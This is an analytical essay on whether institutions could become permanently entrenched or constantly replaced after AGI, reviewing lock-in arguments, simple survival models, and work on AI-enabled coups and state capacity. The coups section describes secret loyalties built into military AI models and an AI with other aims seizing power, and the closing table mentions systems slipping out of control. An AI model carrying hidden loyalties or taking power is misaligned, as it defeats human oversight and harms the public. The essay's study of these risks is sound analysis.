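Suppose that a government's first stage lasts ten years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each stage. After five stages, or 310 years, it has a 77 per cent chance of having survived. If it had instead faced a 5 per cent risk every ten years, its chance would be only 20 per cent. Even with doubling stages, a fixed risk per stage eventually brings the government down. It can last indefinitely only if the risk per stage keeps falling. If the risk halves at each stage, from 5 per cent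 to 2.5 and so on, the chance of never failing is about 90 per cent.

The argument also works without a world government. MacAskill thinks a single country could entrench its own constitution this way. He also thinks two countries could sign a treaty enforced by AI systems on both sides, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. Longer lives would give rulers a selfish reason to try, since they would enjoy their power for longer.

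MacAskill supports his claim that people will try to lock in their values with a list of purges, from the crusade against the Cathars to Pol Pot's Cambodia. Several of the regimes on that list were short-lived. Mary I's restoration of Catholicism in England ended with her death after five years, and a Vietnamese invasion removed Pol Pot within four. MacAskill can answer that advanced technology would prevent death and invasion. But his argument also assumes that each period of security makes the next one easier to get. This assumption is its weakest point, because entrenched rulers create enemies among their own supporters and successors, as Genoa's clans did. Superintelligent advisers might warn a ruler about such effects, but they would also advise his rivals unless he alone had access to them.

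MacAskill cites the American founders as a success because their liberal values might last indefinitely if the United States shapes the order that follows AGI. He says those values have survived "in modified but recognisable form". This is a loose standard, since the modifications include abolishing slavery, which the founders' constitution protected. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three, so his forecast depends on something he does not regard as certain.

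### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a handful of people could take over even an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. A company's leaders could build secret loyalty to themselves into models that the armed forces later use. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons and break into its opponents' networks.

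These scenarios assume that AI can do most of what a coup now needs people for, that opponents have nothing comparable, and that the AI obeys the plotters. Obedience is again the weakest assumption. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* noted that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to control them, which would make it very easy for a system with other aims to take power for itself. This risk might not deter plotters, who could misjudge their odds as Treisman's dictators often did. But it makes such a coup less likely to produce a lasting human dictatorship than its organisers would hope.

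### States that fall behind

Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AGI could push free societies out of the "narrow corridor", Acemoglu and Robinson's term for the conditions in which such societies survive, where neither the state nor society overpowers the other. AGI could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state with unlimited means of surveillance. Or it could spread quickly to companies and private groups until the state could no longer govern them, producing an "absent Leviathan". Bullock and colleagues describe liberal institutions as an equilibrium that depends on both history and technology and is not guaranteed to last.

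They assume AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. For the absent state, they must also assume that private groups adopt it faster than governments can adapt. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slower governments will by default break up or shrink to a few core functions. The assumption about speed fits the tax department that was slow to act on its fraud warnings, but it fits armies and intelligence services less well. The United States and China hold most of the computing power, and in Carvalho's extreme scenario security concerns lead the top AI companies to partner with the state. A state that shrinks to its core might therefore lose its licensing boards and school inspectorates but keep its police and courts.

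*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how frequent crises could erode a state's capacity. As crises become more common, officials find that money spent on rapid response brings better returns than money spent on deep expertise, so over time they become very good at reacting to crises and lose the ability to prevent them. This assumes that expertise stays expensive, but AI might make it cheap. If the assumption holds, government agencies would survive in name while people lost influence over what they did, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

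### Would endless change rule out stable institutions?

Levitsky and Murillo observed that people do not invest in rules they expect to lose. If AI kept changing the circumstances that laws were written for, the same could happen in rich democracies.

Suppose that learning a set of rules is worthwhile only if the rules are expected to last more than four years. If most people learn the rules, they also defend them, and the chance of replacement is 5 per cent a year, so the rules last twenty years on average. If few people learn them, the chance is 40 per cent and they last two and a half years. Learning is therefore worthwhile only if most others do it, and the same rules can be durable or fragile depending on what people expect. Now suppose technology adds 25 percentage points to the yearly risk, regardless of how many people learn the rules. Even rules that everybody has learned then last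 only a little over three years on average, which is too short to justify the effort, so the durable outcome is no longer possible.

AI tutors could cut the cost of learning an institution's rules from 4 to 1. Learning them would then be worthwhile even at the highest risk considered, a 65 per cent chance each year that the rules end, which means they last about a year and a half. This would make people more willing to use new institutions without giving them much reason to defend them, because they would have put so little into learning the rules that they would lose almost nothing when the rules ended.

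Capoccia and Kelemen's criticalness score is lower when a juncture's legacy is shorter. Suppose a two-year intelligence explosion raises the probability of some outcome from 0.2 to 0.9, the same jump as in the German example. If the legacy lasts 100 years, the score is 0.633 × ln(100/2), or about 2.5. If it lasts three years, the score is 0.633 × ln(3/2), or about 0.3, and the period hardly counts as a juncture. The definition of a critical juncture supports the same conclusion, because it requires choices to matter more than they did before or will afterwards. If every year were equally open, institutions would change constantly and there would be no critical junctures.

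Calendar years may be the wrong unit for a machine-run agency. If technology moved ten times as fast after the juncture as during it, a rule that lasted three years would have survived thirty years' worth of change, and the score would rise to about 1.7. Calendar years are still the relevant unit for a person deciding whether to train as a lawyer.

The main reply is that somebody may stop the change. Finnveden and colleagues note that if AI sped up politics as much as research, a person could live through many wars and shifts of power in a single year, so leaders who wanted only to survive would have a strong motive to slow the change. They also argue that a society with a 1 per cent chance each year of entering an arrangement it cannot leave has a 63 per cent chance of entering one within a century. Page's theorem that starting points stop mattering in the long run applies only if a system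 can get from any state to any other, and an inescapable arrangement breaks that condition. Constant change would then eventually lead to a lasting order. But the argument assumes that an inescapable arrangement is possible, and history has not yet produced one.

Stopping the change also requires control over every rival who could continue it. In the autumn of 2026, no single government or company could set the pace. The heads of several leading laboratories favoured a joint slowdown, but the American president and the main chip supplier opposed it.

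The other reply is that AI-enforced rules may not need anyone's investment. If AI systems run the courts and the police, it matters less whether lawyers have built careers around the code. A contributor to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online discussion of superintelligence, asks why a benevolent superintelligence should have fixed rules at all, since it could tell people whether a particular act would get them into trouble. In such a society the rules might change every day while the system that made them lasted for centuries. That institution would be durable but wouldn't give citizens much protection. Many legal rights exist because people do not trust the authorities to decide each case well, and the proposal depends on this distrust no longer being necessary.

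This reply is strongest once AI does nearly all the work of government. During a transition, human judges, officials and investors would still run much of it, and their expectations would still matter.

### What would count as evidence

| What to observe | Favours very durable institutions | Favours constant replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience of AI systems | Systems keep to their instructions through years of new experience | Developers keep finding systems that have slipped out of control |
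| Gap between the strongest AI and its rivals | One country or company pulls steadily ahead | Rivals match each advance within months |
| Armies and police | Machines under one chain of command replace people who could refuse orders | Several independent bodies must agree before the machines act |
| Pace of AI progress | Governments agree a limit and can enforce it for years | Each agreed limit collapses when a rival breaks it |
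| Private commitments | Firms sign long contracts and people train for careers under the new rules | Contracts shorten and firms wait for the next set of rules |
| Replacement of constitutions | The rate falls well below the historical 3.6 per cent a year | The rate rises and stays high |

The rows about armies and rivals are harder to interpret, because dividing power among several bodies could also produce a stable balance. MacAskill thinks a world could keep its division of power indefinitely if defence were much easier than attack. Long private contracts will probably give the earliest sign of whether institutions are durable, since firms must decide whether to sign them years before anyone can count how many constitutions have been replaced. A few quiet years would be poor evidence of durability, as they were in Genoa before 1164.
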